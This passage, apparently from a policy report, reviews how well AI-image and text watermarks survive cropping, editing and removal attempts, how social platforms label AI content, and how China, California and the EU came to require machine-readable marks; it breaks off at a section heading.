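In July 2026 Meta released a preview of a detector for the invisible watermark in its own AI images. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of the detector on 40 images from Meta's generator. The detector verified all 40, but failed on 55 percent of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. But people routinely crop pictures, often just to fit a phone screen.

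Other watermarks differ greatly in how well they withstand cropping. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, watermarked 85 images, altered them and measured the share of each mark's bits that the detector still read correctly. After ordinary JPEG compression, four of the leading methods (PixelSeal, WAM, TrustMark and Video Seal) scored about 98 percent or more. The researchers then cropped each image to the middle half of its width and height, leaving a quarter of the picture. WAM still scored 96 percent and PixelSeal 83 percent, but TrustMark and Video Seal fell to about 50 percent, which is what a detector would score by guessing.

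A mark can still be detectable after the number it carries has been damaged. After compression, PixelSeal's weaker setting kept 98.8 percent of its bits, and every image passed a test for a number that the tester already knew. But all 256 bits were correct in only 32 percent of the images. A viewer who uses the number to look up a lost C2PA record needs all of it to be correct. TrustMark, which includes an error-correcting code, recovered the exact number from every compressed image at its default strength, but cropping destroys its mark.

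Fingerprints can identify some images when watermarks fail. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark and fingerprints together on images they had altered in 35 ways, some severe. At least one of the two methods identified 69 percent of the altered copies.

People also edit pictures with AI, which redraws parts of the image and could erase a mark by accident. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight watermarks that can be built into generation, using five AI editors and edits such as swapping an object or changing the style. At a false positive rate of about 1 percent, seven of the marks had detection rates of 98.6 to 100 percent after editing. The rate for the eighth, an older method called Tree-Ring, fell to between 63 and 80 percent, depending on the editor.

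The differences between marks widened when Lee and Cho also blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the edited images. Average detection fell to 36–47 percent for Tree-Ring and 80–93 percent for two other marks, but stayed above 99 percent for the best four. Five AI edits in a row reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate from 98 to 6 percent, while five of the other marks were still detected 100 percent of the time.

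Results are weaker when the person adding the mark can't change the generator. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a mark for this situation. With one version, the test detected the mark in 88.8 percent of images before editing and in 74.6 percent of those afterwards, or about two thirds of all the images. However, the test allowed a false positive rate of 20 percent, meaning one genuine picture in five could be wrongly flagged, which is too many to justify accusing a photographer of faking a picture.

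Together, the benchmarks suggest that a well-chosen image watermark can survive most of what ordinary users do to a picture. But they don't show that the products people use have such watermarks, and the Reuters test gives reason to doubt it.

### Text before and after editing

Text watermarks are less reliable even before anyone edits the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in 39 percent of unedited 200-token passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. On code, it performed close to chance. Most of the programs were short, and 25 to 31 percent were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

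These rates are far below those OpenAI and Mistral report for their own marks, partly because Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the signal over the passage. Google's software also includes a trained detector, which might do better. A company may also run its watermark at higher strength, but outsiders can't check the settings.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that text watermarks largely survive light editing, but that paraphrasing weakens them substantially and translation destroys them. The editing does have to be light. Rijo's article on OpenAI's text watermark reports that detection fell to 17 percent after 25 percent of the words had changed, and a careful editor could easily change that many.

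### Deliberate attacks

Researchers also test marks against deliberate attempts to remove them. *SERUM* (2026) describes an image watermark that was detected more than 99 percent of the time under most of the attacks tested and 88 to 91 percent of the time under the two harshest, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection rates for several older marks fell sharply under the same two attacks.

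*WaveMark* (2026) tests another new image mark and reports the share of bits that the detector reads correctly, which must exceed about 72 percent for a detection. The share was 100 percent on untouched images, 79 percent under one strong attack and 54 percent under another, so only the second attack prevented detection. That attack also changed the pictures substantially, which would make it useless to someone who wants to pass off one particular image.

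Both sets of results come from the marks' own designers, who chose the attacks and the competing marks. Marks tend to do worse against changes they weren't designed to withstand. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that marks added to finished pictures performed much worse under unfamiliar kinds of damage, such as blur, while marks built into the generation process continued to perform well. A good score against the attacks of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how a mark will perform against those of 2028.

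### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the content significantly worse. It proves that, under two assumptions, no design can be strong, even if the attacker doesn't have the key. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make changes that often preserve the quality and that can lead, step by step, to a wide range of other good versions.

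The theorem follows from the need for a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unmarked content has to treat nearly all possible good answers as unmarked, so the marked ones are a small minority. An attacker with both abilities can therefore turn a marked answer into an unmarked one without losing quality. Zhang and colleagues also used such an attack to remove three watermarks for language models and others for image models, with only minor losses in quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as AI models improve.

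The assumptions can still fail in particular cases. Someone who can't tell a sound legal argument from a subtly flawed one can't check whether a rewritten brief is as good as the original. An attacker with an excellent unmarked model for rewriting could have used it to write the text instead. The theorem therefore matters most when the marked model is better than anything the attacker can run privately.

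It also doesn't apply to people who don't try to remove the mark. A student who pastes an answer into an essay unchanged, or a person who forwards the picture of the flooded station in Milan because it looks dramatic, leaves the mark alone. For them, the relevant evidence is the benchmarks on cropping, compression and light editing, where the better image marks do well. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching "only 90% of cases" would still be "a great leap from 0". But a government that wants to stop a well-funded disinformation campaign shouldn't rely on watermarks, since the campaign's staff can attack the mark or use a model without one.

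### Marks on genuine content

Someone without the key can also produce content that a detector accepts as marked, which security researchers call "spoofing". Gloaguen and colleagues note that a forger could use this to attribute malicious text to a company whose model didn't generate it.

A forged mark on a genuine photograph may do more harm. If the station really did flood and someone added a generator's watermark to a photograph of it, the detector would label the photograph AI-generated. The officials responsible for the drains could then dismiss it as a fake. Making watermarks harder to remove doesn't help, because the forged mark would also survive cropping and compression.

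Signed metadata is much harder to forge, because the forger would need the company's private key. Its weak point is the lookup that reconnects a picture with metadata it has lost. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that a false match gives a picture another picture's history, and that an attacker might cause one on purpose to use the other picture's credentials. Some text watermarks let anyone with a public key check for the mark without being able to forge it, according to Nemecek and colleagues, but Google and Anthropic do not use these watermarks.

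An authentic mark can also mislead, because it shows that a model was involved but not whether the model or a person did most of the work. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, explains that Google adds its SynthID mark to content its tools have generated or altered. If a photographer uses one of these tools to remove a lamp post from a real picture of the flood, the result may test positive. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude can carry Claude's mark.

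### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see AI pictures on social media, where the platform decides whether to look for a mark and whether to tell viewers. In October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only what people had made with its in-app tool.

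The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same month. The reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice. It was in a description they had to click to open, and it read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

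One video can't show how often platforms label content, but eight platforms are unlikely to have deleted its record by coincidence. Platforms may still read a record before deleting it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many read C2PA data and sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) traces many of the remaining failures to metadata formats.

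| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's metadata |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Meta's metadata, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Meta's metadata, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | C2PA records, which Google and OpenAI use |

Meta's generator wrote its AI notice into ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs into C2PA records and used different versions of that standard. LinkedIn and Pinterest could each read the marks of two of the three generators, which fits their score of 67 percent. Every generator had added a mark, but the platforms missed many of them because they were checking for a different one. IPTC recommends that generators write the notice in both formats. It maintains one of the two, but its advice is easy to follow and would probably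 have prevented several of these failures.

Indicator's testers were not trying to hide anything, so platforms would probably do worse against a deceptive user. AI Forensics examined AI content that other people had posted. About half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label, compared with 23 percent on Instagram, where the sample was only 13 posts.

Creators can label their own posts, which might explain why TikTok did better here than in Indicator's test. But many creators don't label them. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that within days, more than three million people watched an unlabelled TikTok video in which a fake Trump voice berated the cabinet.

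### When marked content is rare

Even a good detector can be wrong about half the time when it reports a mark, if few of the pictures it checks are marked. For example, a detector might find 90 percent of marked pictures and wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are marked, it finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so about 91 percent of its positive results are right. If only 100 are marked, it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900, so about 48 percent are right.

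The detector is equally accurate in both cases. In the second case, there are so many unmarked pictures that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. A teacher who checks essays from a class that rarely uses AI has the same problem. The text detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested would do worse. If it detects 39 percent of marked texts and 1 percent of all texts are marked, about 28 percent of its positive results would be correct.

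Real false positive rates can be higher than 1 percent. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the detectors for TrustMark reported a mark in 2.1 to 4.4 percent of single checks on unmarked images, and 5.9 to 15.3 percent of those images set off the detector in at least one of four versions. At the single-check rates, if 1 percent of pictures were marked and the detector found 90 percent of them, 17 to 30 percent of its positive results would be correct. These false positives occur because TrustMark's error correction sometimes turns random bits into a valid code.

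Checking an image for the specific number that the company put into it is a good way to avoid false alarms. With that test, none of the 85 unmarked images produced a false match. A sample this small can't rule out a false-match rate of about 4 percent, but in theory the chance is below one in a million. Text watermarks have less signal to spare, so they lose more detections when false alarms are reduced.

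Fingerprint searches can also produce false matches, and these become more frequent as the database grows. If one comparison in ten million produces a false match, a database of 100,000 pictures will return one about once every 100 searches, and a database of ten million will return an average of one per search.

### When no mark is found

A negative result from a watermark detector is weak evidence that a person made something. The generator may not have marked its output, or may have produced it before the company introduced marks. Editing may have destroyed the mark, or the text may be too short to hold one. The detector may also miss another company's mark, because the detectors that the EBU reviewed recognise only marks from particular companies' tools.

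A rough calculation shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and 38 percent of those are marked, matching the share of generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found to add marks. An ideal service that could read every company's mark, with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false positives, would find 68 of the 76 marked pictures. About 920 pictures would test negative, and about 130 of them would be AI-generated. A negative result would therefore lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 20 to about 14 percent. It would lower that chance much further if nearly all generators added marks.

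### How labels change what viewers believe

Labels are useful only if viewers notice and understand them. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake, according to The Washington Post. Their finding supports clear labels but offers little support for a notice like YouTube's, which viewers had to open a description to find.

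Viewers can also misread a label they notice. Someone who takes "AI-generated" to mean "false" would reject a charity's honest illustration of flood risk. Indicator lists users' trouble interpreting AI labels among the problems that better detection won't solve.

Patchy labelling may also affect how people see unlabelled content. Viewers used to seeing labels on AI pictures might assume an unlabelled picture is real, although the platforms in Indicator's tests failed to label many AI pictures. Others might stop trusting photographs. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus-University in Weimar, warned in remarks quoted by IPTC that "inconsistent and incomplete" labelling could have unexpected consequences for online trust. This concern is plausible but unmeasured. Evidence that labels inform people doesn't settle it, because a viewer can understand every label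 and still draw the wrong conclusion from a missing one.

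## How deepfake rules grew into technical marking standards

In Indicator's tests, platforms missed many marks because they looked for a different format from the one the generator had used. Lawmakers in China, California and the European Union now specify, in varying detail, what companies must put into a file and who has to read it. All three started with the simpler idea that someone who publishes a deepfake should attach a visible notice. They later extended the duty to the companies that make the generators, and then to marks that software can read.

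### China, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 a Chinese internet user posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which one actress's face replaced another's. The clip went viral and set off an argument about copyright and people's rights to their own likeness. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Rules on online audio and video followed in November. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes them as probably a hasty response to the outcry over Zao.

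China's 2019 rules required online services and their users to put "conspicuous marks" on audio and video altered with technologies such as deep learning, according to China Services Info's *China issues regulation for online audio, video services*. Services also had to verify users' identities. If they found someone using such material to spread rumours, they had to refute the rumour and report it to the authorities, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020). But the rules were vague about which applications they covered and how to label the content.

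The next step resulted partly from lobbying by Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology. The report proposed "deep synthesis" instead and described many harmless uses, including image enhancement and text generation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, adopted the new term in its 2022 provisions and defined it broadly enough to cover those uses. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's effort may have partly backfired, because a rule first meant for face swaps now also covered chatbots.

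The 2022 provisions kept the conspicuous label and made the company offering the tool responsible for it. According to the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 17 requires the label on output that could confuse or mislead the public, such as imitated voices, swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes and text that appears to come from a person. Companies whose tools fall outside that list must still give users a way to add a label. A new Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything the service produces or edits, in a form that doesn't interfere with its use, and a new Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label.

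The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI cover labelling in a single sentence. Article 12, in CYRILLA's translation, requires providers to label images, videos and other generated content in accordance with the 2022 provisions. Companies therefore had to add a hidden mark, but neither regulation specified what the mark should contain or where a platform should look for it.

### The 2025 labelling measures and their standard

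The labelling measures of March 2025, in force since 1 September 2025, take the list of services that could confuse the public from Article 17 of the 2022 provisions and the hidden mark from Article 16, then explain how to carry out each duty. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, adds the measurements. In Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the translator considers such a standard almost equal in authority to a law, and often more useful to the engineers who have to comply.

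Under the standard, a visible label on a video has to combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word such as "generated". It must appear in the opening frame, at an edge or corner, for at least two seconds at normal speed. The height of the letters must be at least 5 percent of the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 video. For text, a superscript "AI" is enough. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short, long, short, short).

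The hidden label goes in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC". The field records whether the content is AI-generated, the name of the service that made it, a unique number for the content, and the name and reference number of the platform that distributed it. It also has two reserved spaces, and companies can use the first for security data that protects the label from tampering. The standard permits watermarks but does not require them.

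Platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload and act on what they find, as the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label showing that the content is AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No hidden label, but the user declares it AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
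| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |

The platform then writes its own name and a reference number into the metadata. If it wrongly suspects a genuine video, the measures give the person who posted it no procedure for contesting the suspicion. They also set no error rate for these suspicions, but they do prohibit harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling.

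Users must also declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may supply tools for removing or forging labels. A user can ask a provider for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user's responsibilities clear in the service agreement and then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials. Companies must also include labelling materials when they file with the algorithm registry.

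In February 2026, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained why the regulator chose metadata over watermarks as the main technical method (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Yu acknowledged that the industry considers watermarks robust, but argued that many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills to handle them, and that metadata was a moderately difficult alternative. For similar reasons, the regulator didn't make platforms run detection software on every upload, and the hidden label records only the most recent platform. If a video passes through three platforms, investigators can see who generated it and who distributed it last, but not which platforms it passed through in between.

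### Enforcement in China since September 2025

Four months after the measures took effect, major generators including Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, according to Yu's article. Large platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million pieces. These totals show that companies built the system on a large scale, but the share of AI-generated posts that carried a notice is unknown because nobody knows how many such posts there were. In an official survey a month after the start, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 percent thought the labels helped them identify AI content, but the survey didn't test whether they could actually identify it.

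The CAC has also punished users and companies. By February 2026 it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, as TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports. In March it told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools, according to Yicai Global (2026).

In April the regulator summoned the operators of three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Inspectors had found ineffective labelling in all three, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the authorities issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the individuals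 responsible. *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures and the 2025 measures among the legal grounds, so the older rules remained in use alongside the newer ones.

A small Sichuan firm that ran a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat fared worse than ByteDance. The CAC published its case in September. The firm's output had neither visible nor hidden labels, and files that users exported were also unlabelled. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that the regulator ordered the product offline. The firm had also skipped the required security assessment, so the case doesn't show that missing labels alone would have led to the same penalty.

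The largest enforcement figures are the least useful for assessing labelling. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a nationwide campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps by September. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Most of this material would have been illegal even with a label, and the published total doesn't separate out items removed only because they lacked one.

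### California: from election videos to cameras

California passed two narrow deepfake laws in 2019. AB 602 let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. AB 730 prohibited the malicious distribution of deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, unless it carried a notice disclosing the manipulation. On a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as any other text. Both laws applied to the people who made or spread the material and required nothing of the companies whose software they used.

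Such notices can conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. AB 2839, a broader 2024 election law, required labels even on parody. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, partly because a notice of the required size would have filled the whole screen in the case before the court. Unlike a visible label, a hidden mark does not force a speaker to add words to the message.

SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act* of 2024, applies to companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and that are accessible in California. These companies must build a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users the option of a visible label and provide a free public detector. The Act doesn't require marks in text, which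 is the hardest medium to mark.

The hidden disclosure has to follow "widely accepted industry standards" and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata is unlikely to meet the second condition because a screenshot removes it, so the rule favours watermarks without naming them. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve the system's ability to mark its output. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

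AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed the start of SB 942 from January to 2 August 2026, the day on which the EU's marking duty began. It also extended the law to other companies, with later dates:

| Who | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Large generators | 2 August 2026 | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, free detector |
| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Read standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly remove it |
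| Sites that host AI systems for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028, for new devices | Offer users a hidden record of origin, switched on by default |

The platform duty addresses a failure seen in the Washington Post's test, in which all eight platforms removed a video's C2PA record. The duty on camera makers provides positive evidence of where a picture came from, in the form of a record signed by the camera, which the Chinese and EU marking rules do not. Such records will take years to become common, since people keep old phones and can switch the feature off. Until then, viewers would be wrong to treat a photograph without one as suspicious.

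### The European Union: one article and three drafts

The EU also began with visible notices. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required people who used an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose it, but did not require the system's provider to mark the output. The final Act of 2024 kept the disclosure duty in Article 50(4) and added Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic text, pictures, sound and video whether or not they could deceive anyone. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, such as a program that corrects a photograph's brightness.

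Article 50(2) leaves the meaning of words such as "robust" and "reliable" to other documents. According to the European Commission, six independent experts drafted the code of practice that sets out what these words mean in practice, with comments from more than 187 participants. They published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the final text on 10 June 2026. The law firms Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), and Slaughter and May (2026) describe how the text changed.

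| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of marks | Several layers, unspecified (December) | At least two in most cases |
| Publicly readable watermark | Mandatory for images, audio and video (March) | One of several options |
| Fingerprints and logs | Required "where necessary" (December) | Optional |
| Companies that supply only the underlying model | Binding duties (December) | Encouragement to mark |
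| Visible labels | Had to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" (December) | The distinction is optional |
| Compatibility of watermark detectors | No fixed solution | Required by 2 February 2027 |

The change for model suppliers could matter a lot. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that image generators built on another company's model were much less likely to mark their images than generators from the model's own developer. A binding duty on model developers would have addressed this at the source. But Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, so the drafters had a weak legal basis for such a duty. The final code lets a product company rely on its supplier's mark, but the company remains responsible for the result.

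### Two layers, 200 tokens and free detectors

For most pictures, audio, video and documents, signatories must use both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. One layer of marking is enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed environment, such as a teaching device whose images cannot be exported.

Plain text also needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. Signatories must watermark passages of more than 200 tokens because the drafters judged that current techniques offer at least basic reliability at that length. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve. The current threshold is optimistic, as OpenAI's own results for 200-token passages showed.

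Signatories must also provide a way to check their marks, by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Access must normally be free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, but never researchers, journalists, fact-checkers or public authorities. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts, since an unreliable result could lead to a false accusation.

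Under the European Commission's code, users who run content through a company's detector can download the result as a signed file containing a hash of the content, which would let a newspaper prove later what it had tested and when. The company must delete the uploaded content immediately. If it replaces its detector, the new one must recognise older marks, and if it goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities.

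At the moment, a fact-checker has to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn, as IPTC points out. This is slow, and it also multiplies false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 percent, a genuine picture has an 18 percent chance of setting off at least one of them. By 2 February 2027, signatories must therefore adopt at least one of these solutions:

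- a shared technical interface that sends a query to the right detector
- a "signpost", which is a simple mark that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- another arrangement that works comparably well

A signpost would avoid most unnecessary checks, but anyone who can read it can also test whether they have erased it. The code requires safeguards against misuse and forbids solutions that weaken other watermarks in the content. Signatories may choose different options, so a single search box covering every company is still not guaranteed.

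### Dates, signatories and fines

Since 2 August 2026, professional users have had to label deepfakes, and providers have had to mark the output of any system placed on the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply. An image generator launched in May 2026 could therefore legally produce unmarked pictures until the December deadline, while one launched in September had to mark them from the start.

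The Digital Omnibus also added a deepfake ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, under conditions described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Marking or labelling the images does not make such a system lawful. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark output. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000 for unmarked output.

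By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code. The European Commission (2026) counts 103 signatories to the section on marking and 219 to the section on visible labels, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section, as did Black Forest Labs, whose models many other image generators use. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, but they still have to obey Article 50(2).

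By early December 2026, no fine for missing marks had become public in the EU or California. This is unsurprising, since the EU's grace period had only just ended. The Chinese rules are almost a year older and have a longer enforcement record, so the difference in numbers is poor evidence that European or Californian authorities will be more lenient than China's.

### One video under three laws

Suppose someone uses a popular new generator to make a 20-second video of Milan's central station under water and posts it on a large social network. The table shows who would have to do what in each jurisdiction, assuming the European provider has signed the code.

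| | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Visible label at the start; "AIGC" metadata; watermark optional | Hidden disclosure that is hard to remove; visible label as an option | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Person posting | Must declare and label it | No duty under SB 942 | Must label it if acting professionally |
| Platform | Must check metadata and show a notice | Must show standard provenance data from 2027 | No marking duty under Article 50; the code encourages keeping metadata |
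| Viewer who wants to check | No public detector required | Free detector from the provider | Free detector; compatible systems from February 2027 |

If the file arrives intact, a viewer in China is the most likely to see a notice, because the generator has put one in the opening frame and the platform has to add another. In California, the platform's duty does not begin until 2027. A viewer in Europe may see no notice if a private person posted the video as a joke, because the law then requires only the hidden marks.

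The results change if somebody records the video from a screen, cuts off the first two seconds and posts the copy. In China, the copy has neither the metadata nor the visible label, so the platform has to warn viewers only if the person posting declares the video AI-generated or the platform detects other traces of AI. In the EU, the watermark may survive, and a viewer who correctly suspects which company's AI made the video can check it with that company's detector. The same may be true in California, but the platform there has to look only for provenance data in a widely adopted standard format, which the copy probably no longer contains. The European system is therefore more useful to viewers who check whether a video is AI-generated, although the Chinese system is better at informing people who never think to check.

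Slaughter and May point out that it is unclear how far the generator's provider or the platform should be liable in the EU if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and it spreads widely. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the code suggests that they build the EU's "AI" icon into their upload pages. Neither document settles whether a platform that does this has done enough.

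India and South Korea have adopted parts of the same model. India's October 2025 draft rules would have required a label covering at least 10 percent of a picture. The final rules of February 2026 dropped that figure but kept the requirement for a prominent label and embedded metadata. Large platforms must also ask users to declare AI content and must take steps to verify those declarations. South Korea included its labelling duty in a general law, the *AI Basic Act*, which took effect in January 2026 with a promise of at least a year without fines.

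### Naming a technique or setting a performance test

China's standard specifies a technique in detail, including the exact spelling of the metadata field, which makes compliance easy to check. An inspector can generate a picture, open the file and see whether the field is there, without a secret key or statistical analysis. The company also knows in advance what the inspector will look for. A shared format lets a platform read every generator's label with the same software, which would have prevented many of the failures in Indicator's tests.

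But a company can comply with such a rule and still produce labels that don't last. Removing or adding the "AIGC" field takes seconds. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video of a flood could write a "confirmed" code into its metadata, and the platform would then have to tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. The measures prohibit such tampering, but the standard leaves technical protection against it optional. Naming a technique in a rule can also keep it in use after it becomes outdated, since companies have little reason to adopt a better one that the law doesn't recognise.

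A performance test would require a result, such as detection after cropping, and let companies decide how to achieve it. The EU code partly takes this approach. It lists ordinary changes that marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, mirroring, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. A signatory may replace the two layers with another technique, even a single one, if it can prove that the replacement performs at least as well.

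The code sets no pass mark. Signatories measure their own error rates on samples they choose and decide which attacks are plausible enough to test. A company could crop its test images by 10 percent, report excellent results and leave out the heavier cropping that people do every day. Meta's detector preview often failed on the images that Reuters had cropped, which shows why the choice of tests matters. An authority could argue that better robustness is feasible because the watermark WAM survived heavier cropping in a benchmark. Meta could reply that the tests used different images and measured different things. Without an agreed benchmark, the authority would have to settle such disputes case by case.

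Setting a limit on false positives is also difficult. At a rate of 1 percent, a platform that checked ten million genuine videos a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them, and at 0.1 percent it would still flag 10,000. With a stricter limit, detectors miss more marked content, especially short text, so a single threshold for all media would be either too easy to meet for images or impossible for a 200-token answer. Once companies know the exact test, they can also design marks that survive the changes used in it and few others.

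Metadata works only if the tools that write and read it use the same format, so a law or standard has good reason to name one, preferably with a compulsory signature. Watermarks can differ, provided that people can find the right detector, but they need to survive alteration, so a performance test makes more sense for them. The test would set separate thresholds for text, images, audio and video, and an independent tester would choose some of the alterations after the company has submitted its system.

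Such figures belong in a standard or a code that officials can revise without passing a new law. China put its measurements into a standard for this reason, and the European Commission's AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years. Small companies could use a mark that their model supplier has already had tested, as the code allows, so they would not each have to pay for laboratory tests. The benchmark itself is still missing, but the code allows the AI Office to endorse one.

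## How narrow rules can become parts of a general AI law

When Chinese officials wrote the 2025 labelling measures, they reused parts of earlier rules on narrower subjects: a list of risky services, a duty to add a hidden mark and a registry for companies' paperwork. Sheehan described this kind of reuse in 2023 and expected it to lead to a general AI law. The reuse has continued, but China still has no such law.

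### Sheehan's argument

A government that wants to regulate AI has to find out what companies are doing, check it, and decide what is good enough. Sheehan argues that China's first targeted rules created tools for these jobs: disclosure requirements, model auditing mechanisms and technical performance standards. Officials can then use the same tools in later rules instead of inventing new ones. The 2022 rules on synthetic media, for example, required companies to file with the algorithm registry that the 2021 rules had set up. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because it makes each further rule easier to build. ("Auditing" is a generous word for the early mechanisms, since companies mostly assessed themselves and sent officials the results.)

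In the 2000s and early 2010s, Chinese ministries governed the internet through narrow regulations, which the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 later drew on. Based on this precedent, Sheehan predicted that narrow AI regulations would also lead to a general law, but faster.

Foreign governments can copy such tools for their own purposes and learn which requirements don't work. For example, a Chinese draft from April 2023 would have required the training data and output of generative AI to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final version was much less restrictive.

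### Four things that carry over

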